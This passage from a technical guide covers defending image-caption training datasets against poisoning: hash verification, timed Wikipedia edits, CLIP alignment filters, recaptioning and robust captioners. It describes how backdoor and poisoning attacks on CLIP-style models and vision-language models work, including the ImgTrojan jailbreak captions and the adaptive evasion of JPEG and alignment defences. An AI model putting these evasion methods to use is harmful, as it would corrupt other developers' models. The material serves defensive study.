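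### What to do when the hashes differ

A team doesn't have to discard every file that doesn't match. It could accept a changed file if its embedding is close to the original's or if its perceptual hash still matches, since that kind of hash is meant to tolerate resizing and re-encoding. Alternatively, it could treat the file as a new item with no history and send it through the later checks.

| Response to a mismatch | Harmless re-encoding | Unrelated picture from a new owner | Picture made to pass the check |
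|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Lost | Stopped | Stopped |
| Accept on a matching perceptual hash | Usually kept | Usually stopped | Accepted |
| Accept on a close embedding | Usually kept | Usually stopped | Accepted |
| Treat as a new item | Kept if it passes later checks | Depends on later checks | Depends on later checks |

An attacker can exploit every response except discarding the file. Researchers have repeatedly altered one picture to match another's perceptual hash. Clean-label poison may take less work, because a perceptual hash is meant to ignore faint changes to the pixels, and Nightshade makes changes of that kind. Someone who bought Biscuit's domain could serve the original beach photograph with such changes added, and the perceptual hash might well still match.

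Embeddings have a similar weakness, because an attacker who knows which network the team uses can adjust a picture until its embedding is close to the original image's. CommonPool publishes CLIP features for every image, so the attacker would also know which embedding to match. The threshold is also hard to set. When the split-view researchers compared LAION-400M images with their embeddings from about nine months earlier, 183 million, or 45% of the dataset, had a similarity below 0.99. A threshold that strict may reject nearly as many images as an exact hash does, and a looser one makes the attack easier. Embeddings also take far more storage than hashes. CommonPool's features fill 75 terabytes, whereas 32-byte hashes for the same images would fill about 0.4.

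Treating a changed file as new is safer, provided the team discards everything recorded about the old one. The old caption, aesthetic score and safety label describe the picture that was replaced.

The search for real attacks suggests a simple first step for sorting mismatches. Among Conceptual Captions domains with more than ten images, only three had both changed files and a registration record that suggested a new owner. A team could therefore discard every mismatch from such domains with very little loss, then treat the remaining mismatches as new items. This rule would miss an attacker who breaks into a server without buying the domain, or a longtime owner who starts serving poisoned files. Only later checks could catch those files.

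### Who checks by default

When the researchers began, only two of the datasets in their survey, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with cryptographic hashes of the images. Among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one compared the hashes.

Hashes have become more widely available since then. After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of LAION-400M, Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M and the three parts of LAION-5B released SHA-256 hashes of the image contents. CommonPool has had them from the start, and *DataComp* (2023) lists the field as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". COYO-700M came with only a perceptual hash. A column called "hash" may not contain a hash of the image. In an earlier version of LAION-5B, the hashes were of the address and caption text, so they stay the same whatever file the server returns.

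Comparing hashes is still optional in img2dataset, the most widely used downloader, which made about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Version 1.47.0 computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of each raw file, but compares it with an expected hash only if the user turns on a separate setting. The documentation recommends that setting to users who "want to be extra safe" and warns that some of the images it rejects are still good.

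DataComp's default download seems to accept files that have changed since they were indexed. Its download script uses img2dataset, and the instructions do not mention comparing hashes. When Hong and colleagues ran the script with default settings, the most common errors were missing files, refused requests and servers that could not be found. If the script had strictly compared hashes, mismatches would probably have been among the most common errors too.

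A team that forgot to turn on checking can often still check the files after downloading them. The img2dataset tool saves the hash of each raw file before resizing the image, so the team can compare the saved hashes with those in the index without downloading anything again.

The example command in the img2dataset documentation uses MD5, an older hash function for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. This could help an attacker who prepared both files in advance and owned the site when the publisher indexed it. It doesn't help someone who later buys an honest photographer's domain, because they would need a second file that matches the hash of the photographer's original. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

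Some downloaders check that a download succeeded, which is easy to confuse with checking that the file is the one that was indexed. The downloader in *Theia* makes sure that each file has arrived complete and is not an error page, and it replaces dead links with new ones from a reserve of 1.7 million. It would still accept a different image supplied by a domain's new owner, as long as the file was complete.

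The hosting platform's own checksums can cause the same confusion. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes for a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. A staff member replied that large files there are already stored under their SHA-256 hashes. Such a hash is enough to verify a download if the dataset contains its images, but if the dataset is a list of addresses, the hash shows only that the list arrived intact.

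The published hashes also need protection. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) points out that whoever administers a central hash registry can quietly rewrite it. It proposes a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers those below it, and a copy of the record on a blockchain. The tree follows the columns of a table, so a mismatch can identify the altered column, such as the captions, rather than an arbitrary block of bytes. A signed manifest gives simpler protection if the team trusts the signer and keeps its own copy.

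### Edits timed to catch a snapshot

An attacker who buys a domain controls it for a year or more. On a site that anyone can edit, a few minutes of control may be enough if the attacker knows when the publisher will copy the page. The same researchers call this kind of timed edit frontrunning.

Wikipedia is their main example. It copies its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict fairly well when it will copy a given article. Most of the researchers' predictions were within half an hour of the actual time. A malicious edit fails if it arrives after the copy, or so early that a volunteer reverses it first. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of the reversals in the data came more than an hour after the edit.

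The 6.5% estimate that the NSA guidance cites is based on these figures. It is the share of English articles for which a well-timed edit could get into the snapshot. The researchers made no edits. The estimate ignores bans and limits on how fast one account can edit, so nobody is likely to reach 6.5% in practice. But it also assumes only one attempt per article, though an attacker interested in a few articles could try repeatedly. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and estimates across the editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

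Several image datasets include pictures from Wikipedia articles, so an attacker could swap a picture or its caption just before the copy is made.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then has to keep his edit in place for the whole copying period. If volunteers take an average of $\Delta = 2.5$ hours to notice vandalism and copying takes $T = 24$ hours, the share of articles this protects is roughly

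$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T} = 1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%.$$

This assumes that the attacker can't use other accounts to put the edit back after a volunteer removes it.

The other defence is to hold the snapshot for a day before releasing it and apply any corrections made in that time. The publisher should accept corrections only from trusted editors, or an attacker could use the hold to delete good material. According to the researchers, volunteers reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day hold would cut the share that remains from about half to a tenth.

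Both defences depend on somebody noticing the edit. Someone will probably correct a false caption on a popular article within a day, but a Nightshade image of a dog in an article about dogs looks right to the volunteers who check it. Rarely read articles and small language editions also have fewer people checking edits.

A team that runs its own crawler can apply the same ideas by visiting sites in random order and fetching pictures from editable pages again a day or two later. If a picture's hash has changed, the team can leave it out until the page stops changing. This requires an extra download for each of those pictures, so it makes more sense for wikis and forums than for the whole web.

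### Poison that was there from the start

A matching hash proves that a file is the one the publisher indexed. A file that was poisoned before it was indexed will still match, whether the attacker posted it on their own blog or in a comment on someone else's site. Graf and colleagues found public comment sections on 3.4% of sampled web pages that crawlers had collected for language models.

Discarding every file that fails the check makes split-view poisoning impossible, but it can make poison from the original crawl more effective against rare concepts. An attacker who wants his files to last will leave them unchanged, so they keep passing, while honest websites re-encode theirs, which then fail. As with the many-websites rule, losing clean pairs means an attacker needs less poison. A loss of 62%, as in Conceptual Captions, would cut the rough estimate for "alien" from 1,400 poison samples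 to about 530. This is a good reason to re-examine changed files from domains that have kept the same owner.

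## Scoring whether a caption matches its image

If an attacker posts a photograph of a cat with the alt text "a dog running in snow" and never changes the file, it will pass every hash check. A caption check can still catch it because the caption doesn't match the image. Developers commonly use CLIP or a similar network to compute an alignment score, which measures how well a caption fits its image, and discard pairs that score too low.

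### How CLIP produces a score

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), CLIP's developers searched for pairs whose text matched any of roughly 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query to cover many subjects.

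At each training step, the encoders turn a batch of $B$ pairs into embeddings, and the training program compares every image with every text in the batch. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(s_{ij}/T)},$$

where $T$ is a scaling factor. The loss is small when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Each caption has a similar loss, which compares it with all the images. Suppose a batch contains Biscuit on the beach, a teapot and a bicycle. Training moves the embedding of Biscuit's photograph towards that of "our dog Biscuit at the beach" and away from those of the other two captions. SigLIP has a slightly different loss, which treats every combination of image and text as a separate yes-or-no question. *DanQing* (2026), which describes a large Chinese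 dataset, notes that this works better with large batches.

After training, the alignment score of an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $t$ is usually their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\| \, \|t\|}.$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let Biscuit's photograph be $v = (2, 1, 2)$, "a dog on a beach" be $(2, 2, 1)$ and "a teapot" be $(2, 1, -2)$. Each of these vectors has length 3, so the scores are

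$$\frac{4 + 2 + 2}{3 \times 3} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 + 1 - 4}{3 \times 3} \approx 0.11.$$

Real scores are much closer together. Shan and colleagues measured an average of 0.33 for pictures that the image generator SDXL drew from prompts, and 0.20 for a model that outputs random noise. (Some papers, such as *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), multiply the score by 100.) In *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026), matching pairs averaged 0.243 (standard deviation 0.040) and 22,200 deliberately mismatched pairs averaged 0.178 (standard deviation 0.044). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that discards 10% of the matching pairs would catch only about 62% of the mismatched ones. All those pictures were of road construction, so matching and mismatched pairs should be easier to separate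 in a mixed web collection, although a cat captioned as a dog should still be harder to detect than a teapot captioned as a dog.

### Choosing a cut-off and a scoring model

The publishers of LAION chose fixed cut-offs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that LAION-400M kept pairs that scored above 0.3, and the English part of LAION-5B kept those above 0.28. The cut-off for other languages was 0.26, according to *ReSpec* (2025). *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the LAION-5B filter discarded about 90% of candidate pairs and left 5.85 billion.

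*DataComp* used a percentile instead and kept the top 30%. This put the cut-off at 0.281 with ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, and at 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. A team that switched to the larger model but kept a cut-off of 0.28 would discard far more than it intended.

A percentile cutoff adjusts to the scoring model, but it removes the same share of the data however much poison there is. If 10% of a small update is dirty-label poison, removing the lowest-scoring 5% must leave at least half of the poison.

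Setting a separate percentile for each website is riskier still, because a rule that keeps the top 30% of captions from each site will keep 30% of those on an attacker's own site, even if they are all false. Separate percentiles seem fair because captions on stock-photo sites describe the picture and captions on blogs often don't, but a cut-off set for each language and applied to all sites is safer.

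Recent reports differ in both the scoring model and the cut-off:

- *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) removes pairs that score below 0.20 with a multilingual version of CLIP.
- *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering web captions with both Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2.
- *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists "cross-modal consistency checks" among the steps that remove severely mismatched captions.
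- *DanQing* keeps pairs whose embeddings, according to Chinese-CLIP, are between 1.06 and 1.24 apart. For embeddings of length 1, that means a cosine similarity between about 0.23 and 0.44, so the filter also removes pairs that match suspiciously well.

Some developers now use a VLM as the judge. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter VLM to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each image followed its text, and discarded images that scored below 60. This removed about a fifth of the photographs from both the English and the Chinese source. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which built a dataset of synthetic images, first tried automated scores but found that they often missed small mismatches. It then switched to a VLM with reasoning ability. This check and an aesthetic filter together removed about 70% of the pairs.

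Scoring the caption phrase by phrase finds small mismatches with less compute. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) first keeps the top 70% of pairs by CLIP similarity, then substitutes phrases in each caption and measures how much the score changes. If replacing "terrier" with another animal hardly changes the score, the image gives little support for that word. The method keeps the pairs whose scores change most, up to half of the original data.

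### What a quality filter throws away

Developers built these filters to improve the finished model. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), DataComp compared filters by training the same CLIP model on each filtered dataset and testing it on dozens of tasks. A filter could rank first in this comparison without removing any poisoned data.

Such a filter also discards honest captions that include information the picture doesn't show. "Grandad would have loved this" under a photograph of a sunset will probably score badly, and so might "Biscuit at Holkham", because CLIP can't recognise the dog or, perhaps, the beach. Captions about rare subjects, or in languages the scoring model learned poorly, are at risk for the same reason. As with strict hash checks, losing clean pairs on a rare subject makes that subject easier to attack.

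*LAION-5B* (2022) calls cosine similarity "only a heuristic" and warns that filtering with it may strengthen the biases CLIP already has. It cites cases where a malicious caption scored higher than a harmless one.

A filter can harm a model in ways that are hard to predict. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra filter for aspect ratio, brightness and how natural a picture looks. The filter didn't measure alignment, but it cut the model's score for drawing legible text from 0.5243 to 0.1180, and the developers dropped it. A team that tightens an alignment cut-off for security should train a small model on the filtered data before adopting the new cut-off.

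### Results on plain mislabelled pairs

The alignment score works well on plain dirty-label poison. Shan and colleagues found that it removed 89% of the poison samples at a false positive rate of 10%. If that held in practice, an attacker who needed 500 poison samples in the training set would have to plant about 4,500. The score removed only 47% of Nightshade's optimised images.

Precision on the mislabelled pairs was 91%, but with that recall and false positive rate, precision can only be that high if about half of the test items are poisoned. Precision would be far lower in a real dataset.

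The clean pairs in the test came from LAION, whose publishers had already removed low-scoring pairs. Raw web captions match their images less well, so a filter would need a lower cut-off to discard only 10% of them, and it would probably miss more of the poison.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, compared several filters on 19 attacks. CLIPScore filtering removes the pairs with the lowest CLIP alignment scores. The Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) puts questions about the image to a VLM and checks the answers against the text. None of the attacks targets an image generator. Eight poison CLIP-style models, nine poison VLMs during fine-tuning, and two come from research on image encoders. They still show which kinds of bad pair a caption check can find. All figures are percentages:

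| Attack | Model under attack | CLIPScore recall | CLIPScore FPR | VDC recall | VDC FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Backdoor | CLIP-style | 97.4 | 4.6 | 98.4 | 31.0 |
| Targeted Poisoning | CLIP-style | 100.0 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| MM-Poison | CLIP-style | 99.7 | 4.7 | 99.2 | 10.1 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP-style | 97.7 | 3.6 | 94.9 | 31.0 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | CLIP-style | 93.7 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 31.1 |
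| C² Attack | CLIP-style | 1.1 | 5.1 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| BadCLIP++ | CLIP-style | 26.3 | 4.9 | 89.7 | 31.0 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | CLIP-style | 9.1 | 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| Shadowcast | VLM | 0.0 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 23.4 |
| MP-Nav | VLM | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| BadMLLM | VLM | 6.5 | 4.4 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| VL-Trojan | VLM | 96.6 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 |
| TrojVLM | VLM | 6.6 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 20.1 |
| BadSem | VLM | 13.2 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 10.7 |
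| TokenSwap | VLM | 6.3 | 3.9 | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | VLM | 7.9 | 4.9 | 14.8 | 10.0 |
| CBV | VLM | 7.6 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| CorruptEncoder | Image encoder | 6.5 | 4.9 | 50.6 | 20.0 |
| PoisonedEncoder | Image encoder | 18.2 | 3.7 | 35.4 | 24.0 |
| **Mean** | | 36.5 | 4.6 | 46.9 | 23.0 |

CLIPScore removed more than 93% of the poison in six attacks and less than 27% in the other thirteen, so its mean recall of 36.5% is a poor summary. In ten of those thirteen, it removed less than 10%. The false positive rates suggest that it discarded roughly the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset, and discarding 5% at random would have worked about as well in many of these cases.

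Discarding 90% of the pairs, as LAION-5B's publishers did, rather than 5% would remove more poison, but it would not reduce the poison's share of the remaining data if poison samples score about the same as clean pairs. In that case, a filter that discards 70% of the poison also discards 70% of the clean data. For image generators, the number of poison samples needed seems to rise and fall with the amount of clean data, so the attacker would lose very little.

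VDC has the higher mean recall, but it also removed nearly a quarter of the clean data. On Text-Guided Backdoor, it caught 74.7% of the poison but discarded 65.5% of the clean pairs. On five attacks, including Shadowcast, it removed a larger share of the clean pairs than of the poison. It clearly outperformed CLIPScore on BadCLIP++, where it found 89.7% of the poison and CLIPScore found 26.3%. A team could reserve a check like VDC for small fine-tuning sets, where a person can review the pairs it flags.

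Recall is also an imperfect guide to whether the attack still works. CLIPScore filtering removed 93.7% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison, but the attack's success rate fell by only 46 percentage points. It removed just 18.2% of the PoisonedEncoder poison, but that attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

### Pairs that look right

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe an attack on VLMs, the kind of model an image team might use to write captions. They tried to make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. Each poison sample is a photograph of Biden with a caption that correctly describes the picture and names him. The attack changes pixel values by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the photograph looks the same to a person, but the VLM's image encoder gives it an embedding close to that of a photograph of Trump.

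During fine-tuning, the model learns to connect that embedding with the words "Joe Biden". It then identifies ordinary photographs of Trump as Biden. This happened more than 95% of the time with 50 poison samples added to 3,500 clean pairs. Xu and colleagues used the same method to make a model describe junk food as healthy.

A picture of Biden with a caption about Biden passes a caption check, and CLIPScore filtering removed none of these pairs in the 19-attack comparison. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that Shadowcast's poison tended to score slightly lower than clean pairs, but a cut-off that discarded 5% of the clean pairs caught only 2% of the poison.

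*ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that even a caption containing obviously malicious text can pass a CLIP similarity check. The attack replaces an image's caption with a jailbreak prompt, which is text that persuades a model to ignore its safety rules. In a set of poisoned image-caption pairs, 78.07% passed a similarity cut-off of 0.3.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because for the similarity test the researchers added the image's original caption after the jailbreak prompt, which raised the score. When they trained a model on pairs in this form, the attack's success rate with one of the two prompts fell from 83.5% to 17.1%. An unpoisoned model complied with 21.6% of the same kind of harmful request when asked directly. So the pairs that passed the filter hardly worked, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the effective pairs would have passed.

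It does expose a practical problem with long captions. The attack still had a success rate of 48.6% when the jailbreak prompt came after the original caption. CLIP's text encoder reads only the first 77 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so any text after that doesn't affect the score. A team with long captions should split them and score each part.

### Why the score misses them

The alignment score measures one pair at a time, but a poisoning attack depends on the combined effect of many pairs. Li and colleagues argue that an attack succeeds when enough training items share a pattern and push the model in the same direction. This doesn't require any caption to fit its image badly. The caption of the bus shelter picture with the pear logo is true, and a filter can't reject it for omitting the logo, because nearly every caption omits something. The link between "cool" and the logo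 shows up only across many such pairs.

To test their argument, Li and colleagues compared the CLIP scores of poisoned pairs from five attacks with those of clean pairs. At full strength, the attacks succeeded between 70% and 100% of the time. A cut-off that discarded 5% of the clean pairs caught at most 13% of the poison from any attack. For BadCLIP, one of the five, it caught 2%, compared with 97.7% in the main comparison. The two experiments may have used differently prepared poison, but the gap is so wide that neither figure reliably indicates how well a filter would catch BadCLIP.

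The score also depends entirely on the features that the scoring model's encoder extracts. Pixel changes that move an image in one network's feature space may barely move it in another's, so the scoring model can give a normal score to an image that badly distorts another model's training. Shan and colleagues suggest that an alignment model customised to respond to the same changes might work better, but they did not build one.

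The encoder can also pick up something that shouldn't count. CLIP responds to words printed inside a picture, so a photograph of a cat with "DOG" written across it may score quite well with a caption about a dog. *T-MARS* (2023) masks any text in the image before computing the score. The program only has to find the text, not read it, so masking takes about a tenth of the computation needed to compare the printed words with the caption.

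### A poisoned scoring model

CLIP's training treats every pair as a correct match, so a scoring model can learn false associations from poisoned data just as an image generator can. Seven of the 19 attacks poison the pre-training of CLIP-style models, the same process that produces scoring models. If such an attack teaches a model that a small yellow square means "banana", the model will give a high score to any picture that has the square and a caption about bananas, and the filter will keep these poisoned pairs. In the split-view experiment on CLIP, a small number of swapped images was enough to plant a false association.

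Outsiders can't check OpenAI's CLIP for this because its training data is not openly accessible, as *LAION-5B* points out. Models trained on LAION's own collections are easier to audit. But those collections also come from the open web, and LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to choose their image-caption pairs, so a fault in CLIP could have affected what the newer models learned.

Testing the scoring model on a few thousand known pairs won't reveal a backdoor unless some of them contain the trigger. Scoring the data with two models from different developers is more promising. Somebody should look at any pair that one model scores high and the other very low. This comparison fails if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages, which is quite possible when their developers crawled the same sites. As with captioning models, the team should record the scoring model's exact version and hash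 next to each score.

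## Replacing web captions with machine-written ones

Recaptioning replaces the web caption in an image-text pair with one written by a VLM, whereas an alignment filter can only keep or discard the pair. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, recaptioning is now standard in the industry. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of 100 million images, uses captions from a single VLM in place of alt text.

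### What recaptioning repairs

Replacing web captions works against any plain dirty-label poison, including pairs that would have passed an alignment filter, and the team doesn't have to discard any clean images. If an attacker's cat photograph has the alt text "a dog running in snow", the captioning model receives only the image and writes something like "a grey cat on a windowsill", which gives the team a correct pair. Replacing captions doesn't help against Nightshade's altered images, because their captions are already correct.

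Recaptioning only partly repairs the data if the team mixes old and new captions, perhaps to keep names like "Biscuit" that a VLM can't supply. If the training program picks the web caption half the time, the model still learns "dog" from the cat picture half the time. A team that wants a mixture should run the alignment check on the web captions first.

Machine-written captions also contain mistakes. *VIVECaption* (2026) reports that VLMs describe things that aren't in the picture, which produces mismatched pairs even without an attacker. These errors probably do less harm than poison, because they are spread over many concepts instead of all shifting one concept towards another, such as "dog" towards "cat".

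Developers choose captioners mainly for quality and speed. In *i1* (2026), five VLMs captioned the same images, and the choice of VLM substantially affected the image generator trained on the captions. GPIC's developers compared candidates on 1,520 images with human-corrected captions, scoring overall quality, counting, spatial relations, attributes and the reading of printed text. A captioner could do well on all five and still be easy to mislead with an altered image, so security-minded teams should also test with altered images.

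### Making the captioner write a false caption

A 2025 study of attacks on captioners surveyed 13 text-to-image models. Eight used VLM captions, two older versions of Stable Diffusion did not, and three had no public information about their captions. The eight included every documented model since DALL-E 3 in 2023. Six of the eight used a public VLM, whose weights an attacker can download and study.

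The researchers call their attack adversarial mislabelling poison, or AMP. To corrupt the concept "cat", the attacker takes a photograph of something else, such as a statue ($x_r$), and a photograph of a cat ($x_t$). He then looks for a faint change $\delta$ that moves the statue's embedding close to the cat's:

$$\min_\delta \; \text{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r + \delta), \phi(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta| < \epsilon.$$

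Here $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any pixel value. The researchers set the limit at 16 out of 255, twice Shadowcast's limit. A person still sees a statue, but the captioner describes a cat. The attacker can accurately label the image "statue" in the page's alt text, so the item is clean-label poison when the crawler collects it. Recaptioning then turns it into a dirty-label pair.

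The researchers tested this attack on three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, using 25 pairs of concepts from each of two image collections. An attempt succeeded only if the caption named the false concept, didn't name the true one, and fit the photograph of the false concept better than the photograph of the true one. The average success rate was 72% on images from LAION-Aesthetic and 91% on Photo-Concept-Bucket, whose photographs are more detailed. The researchers suggest that a plain white background leaves less room to hide the changes. Asking the captioner for a different level of detail made almost no difference.

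### What the false captions do to an image generator

The researchers then fine-tuned three image generators on the results. They used CLIP to sort each generated picture into one of the 100 most common concepts, and counted the attack as successful if CLIP chose anything other than the concept in the prompt. By this measure, a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 9% of the time. The failure rates for the poisoned models were 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX.

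The number of poison samples per concept mattered most at the low end, as these results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 show:

| Poison samples per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

These figures are weak evidence about web-scale datasets. The fine-tuning set had only 12,500 pairs, and a quarter of them were poison, with 125 samples for each of 25 concepts. If the clean pairs were spread evenly over the 100 most common concepts, each concept would have about 94, fewer than the 125 poison samples for each targeted concept. The captioner had also mislabelled every poison sample in the set, whereas a real attacker would have to plant extra images to make up for any that it captioned correctly.

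A single run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, is somewhat better evidence. The training data included 500 poison samples per concept, 2.5% of the data in total, and the attack success rate was 97%.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, altered images worked better than ordinary photographs with false captions (95% against 85%). The researchers guess that the altered pixels cause larger changes to the model's weights. The advantage nearly vanished on SDXL (94% against 93%), and on FLUX the ordinary photographs did slightly better.

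### Captioners that the attacker can't inspect

Fewer than 1% of the standard AMP images misled a captioner they weren't designed for, so the researchers made a stronger version by optimising each image against eight public image encoders at once. These images misled BLIP-3 81% of the time and LLaVA 73%, but CogVLM only 19%, probably because its encoder is newer and was trained differently.

The stronger version also misled commercial captioners, Microsoft's 42% of the time and Google's 45%. Both cost at most $1.50 per 1,000 captions, so an attacker can cheaply test images and plant only the ones that work. After fine-tuning on such images, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an attack success rate of 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. Those rates leave out the images that failed to mislead the captioner. If a developer uses an in-house captioner that outsiders can't query, the attacker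 has to plant images without testing them, and at a 45% success rate would need more than twice as many.

The researchers told both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. Commercial models were still vulnerable to this kind of manipulation in 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes Grok endorsing a recommendation to eat the mushroom shown in an altered photograph of a death cap.

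### Filters and simple image changes

The researchers tested four filters on the finished pairs, each set to discard 5% of the clean pairs. They used CogVLM and the four concept pairs on which the attack worked best, so the defences faced an unusually strong attack.

| Filter | Recall, basic attack | Recall, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 6% | Not reported |
| Caption quality | 1% | Not reported |
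| Training loss | 45% | Not reported |
| Image-caption alignment | 100% | 6% |

The first two filters did no better than discarding pairs at random, because the altered images look good and the false captions are well written. The training-loss filter, which removes pairs on which an existing image generator has a high loss, caught nearly half of the poisoned pairs. But it also tends to discard clean pictures of new or unusual things, which may be the most useful for training.

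The alignment filter caught all the poisoned samples in the basic attack, compared with the 89% that Shan and colleagues measured on false web captions. Recall was probably higher because VLM captions fit clean images more closely, so mismatches stand out more.

A team can also alter the image before captioning it, then attach the new caption to the original file. A little damage to the picture may be enough to destroy the attacker's carefully tuned changes:

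| Change before captioning | False captions, basic | False captions, adaptive | Attack success rate, basic | Attack success rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Gaussian blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression completely stopped the basic attack and takes almost no compute. The adaptive attack evaded it by simulating JPEG compression while tuning the image. It also raised the CLIP similarity between the altered image and the false caption, which is why the alignment filter's recall fell to 6%. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew exactly which defences were in use.

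That assumption may matter less than it seems. The version made for unfamiliar captioners was not designed to withstand either defence, yet 77% of its images produced false captions after JPEG compression, and the alignment filter removed only 13% of its poison samples. JPEG compression and an alignment check are still worth running because they require few resources, but a careful attacker can get past both.

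### Purifying images before captioning

DiffPure cleans an image more thoroughly. It adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, which should also remove the attacker's changes. This cut the adaptive attack's rate of false captions to 1.7%.

However, the captions of clean images got much worse, with their average alignment score falling from 0.31 to 0.24. A cut-off of 0.2 would then discard more than a quarter of the training data. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 clean images with captions written after purification. When given a prompt for two small birds on rocks by the sea, the model produced an image without any birds.

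DiffPure is also slow. Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds per image. At that rate, the 1.3 billion images in *Mage-Flow*'s filtered set would take about 1,850 years on one card. Purifying a fine-tuning set of 50,000 images is feasible, since 32 cards would finish in a day, but the damage to the captions would remain.

Newer methods are faster. *NADD* (2026) reports 1.2 to 24.7 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, depending on the number of diffusion steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a neural compression method that processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while a diffusion method took over an hour. At the compression method's speed, one card could process 1.3 billion images in under eight months. The test used image classifiers rather than captioners. Under attack, the classifiers were right 36% of the time with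 the compression method and 42% with the diffusion method.

The 1.7% figure may not hold against newer attacks, because *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports altered images that still work after both JPEG compression and DiffPure.

### Captioner defences from 2026

VLMs divide an image into small square patches, and the attacker's changes depend on where the patch borders fall. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) found that moving an altered picture by three pixels greatly weakened the attack on LLaVA, while moving it by 14 pixels, the width of a patch, helped much less. The paper's defence lightly smooths each image, then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a random amount, and needs no extra runs of the captioner.

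They tested it with pixel changes as large as AMP's. The measure was CIDEr, which scores how closely captions match ones that people wrote:

| Images from the COCO photo collection | No defence | SmoothShift |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 115.1 | 114.3 |
| Altered | 2.7 | 83.5 |

The defence barely worsens results on clean images, but the attack in this test aimed to spoil captions rather than produce a specific one. In a separate test on questions about text in images, attackers who knew the method and optimised over many random versions partly bypassed it.

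*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses similar changes to find suspicious images. It makes ten copies of each image by cropping, masking, blurring and compressing it, then compares the copies' embeddings with the original's. For a clean image, these embeddings are usually close, and about 95% of clean images pass and get an ordinary caption. For images that fail, the captioner describes the original and all ten copies. If the descriptions differ too much, a language model combines the points that most of them share into one caption.

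The tests of VALD included the attack method that AMP is based on. VALD detected between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images altered by that method, depending on the captioner, and flagged 4% to 7% of clean images. A false alarm slows captioning but loses no data, because a flagged image still gets a caption. An ordinary caption took 1.8 seconds, a caption with the quick check took 1.9, and the full procedure took 22.9. If 5% of images need the full procedure, the average is about 3 seconds, roughly two-thirds longer than for an ordinary caption.

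One of the other attacks crops images as part of its design, and a version of VALD that only cropped images gave no protection against it. The full mixture of changes worked well. An attacker could still try to plan for all the changes at once, much as AMP did with JPEG compression.

A team can also choose a captioner that is harder to mislead. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA on an image encoder trained on altered images. They tried to make the models produce chosen captions for 25 photographs, with three target captions for each. The attack worked almost every time on ordinary LLaVA but mostly failed on the new versions. With the new encoder, the average caption score on clean images fell only from 100.3 to 96.1. The attack changed pixels by at most 8 out of 255, half of AMP's maximum,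 so the new versions might do worse against AMP.

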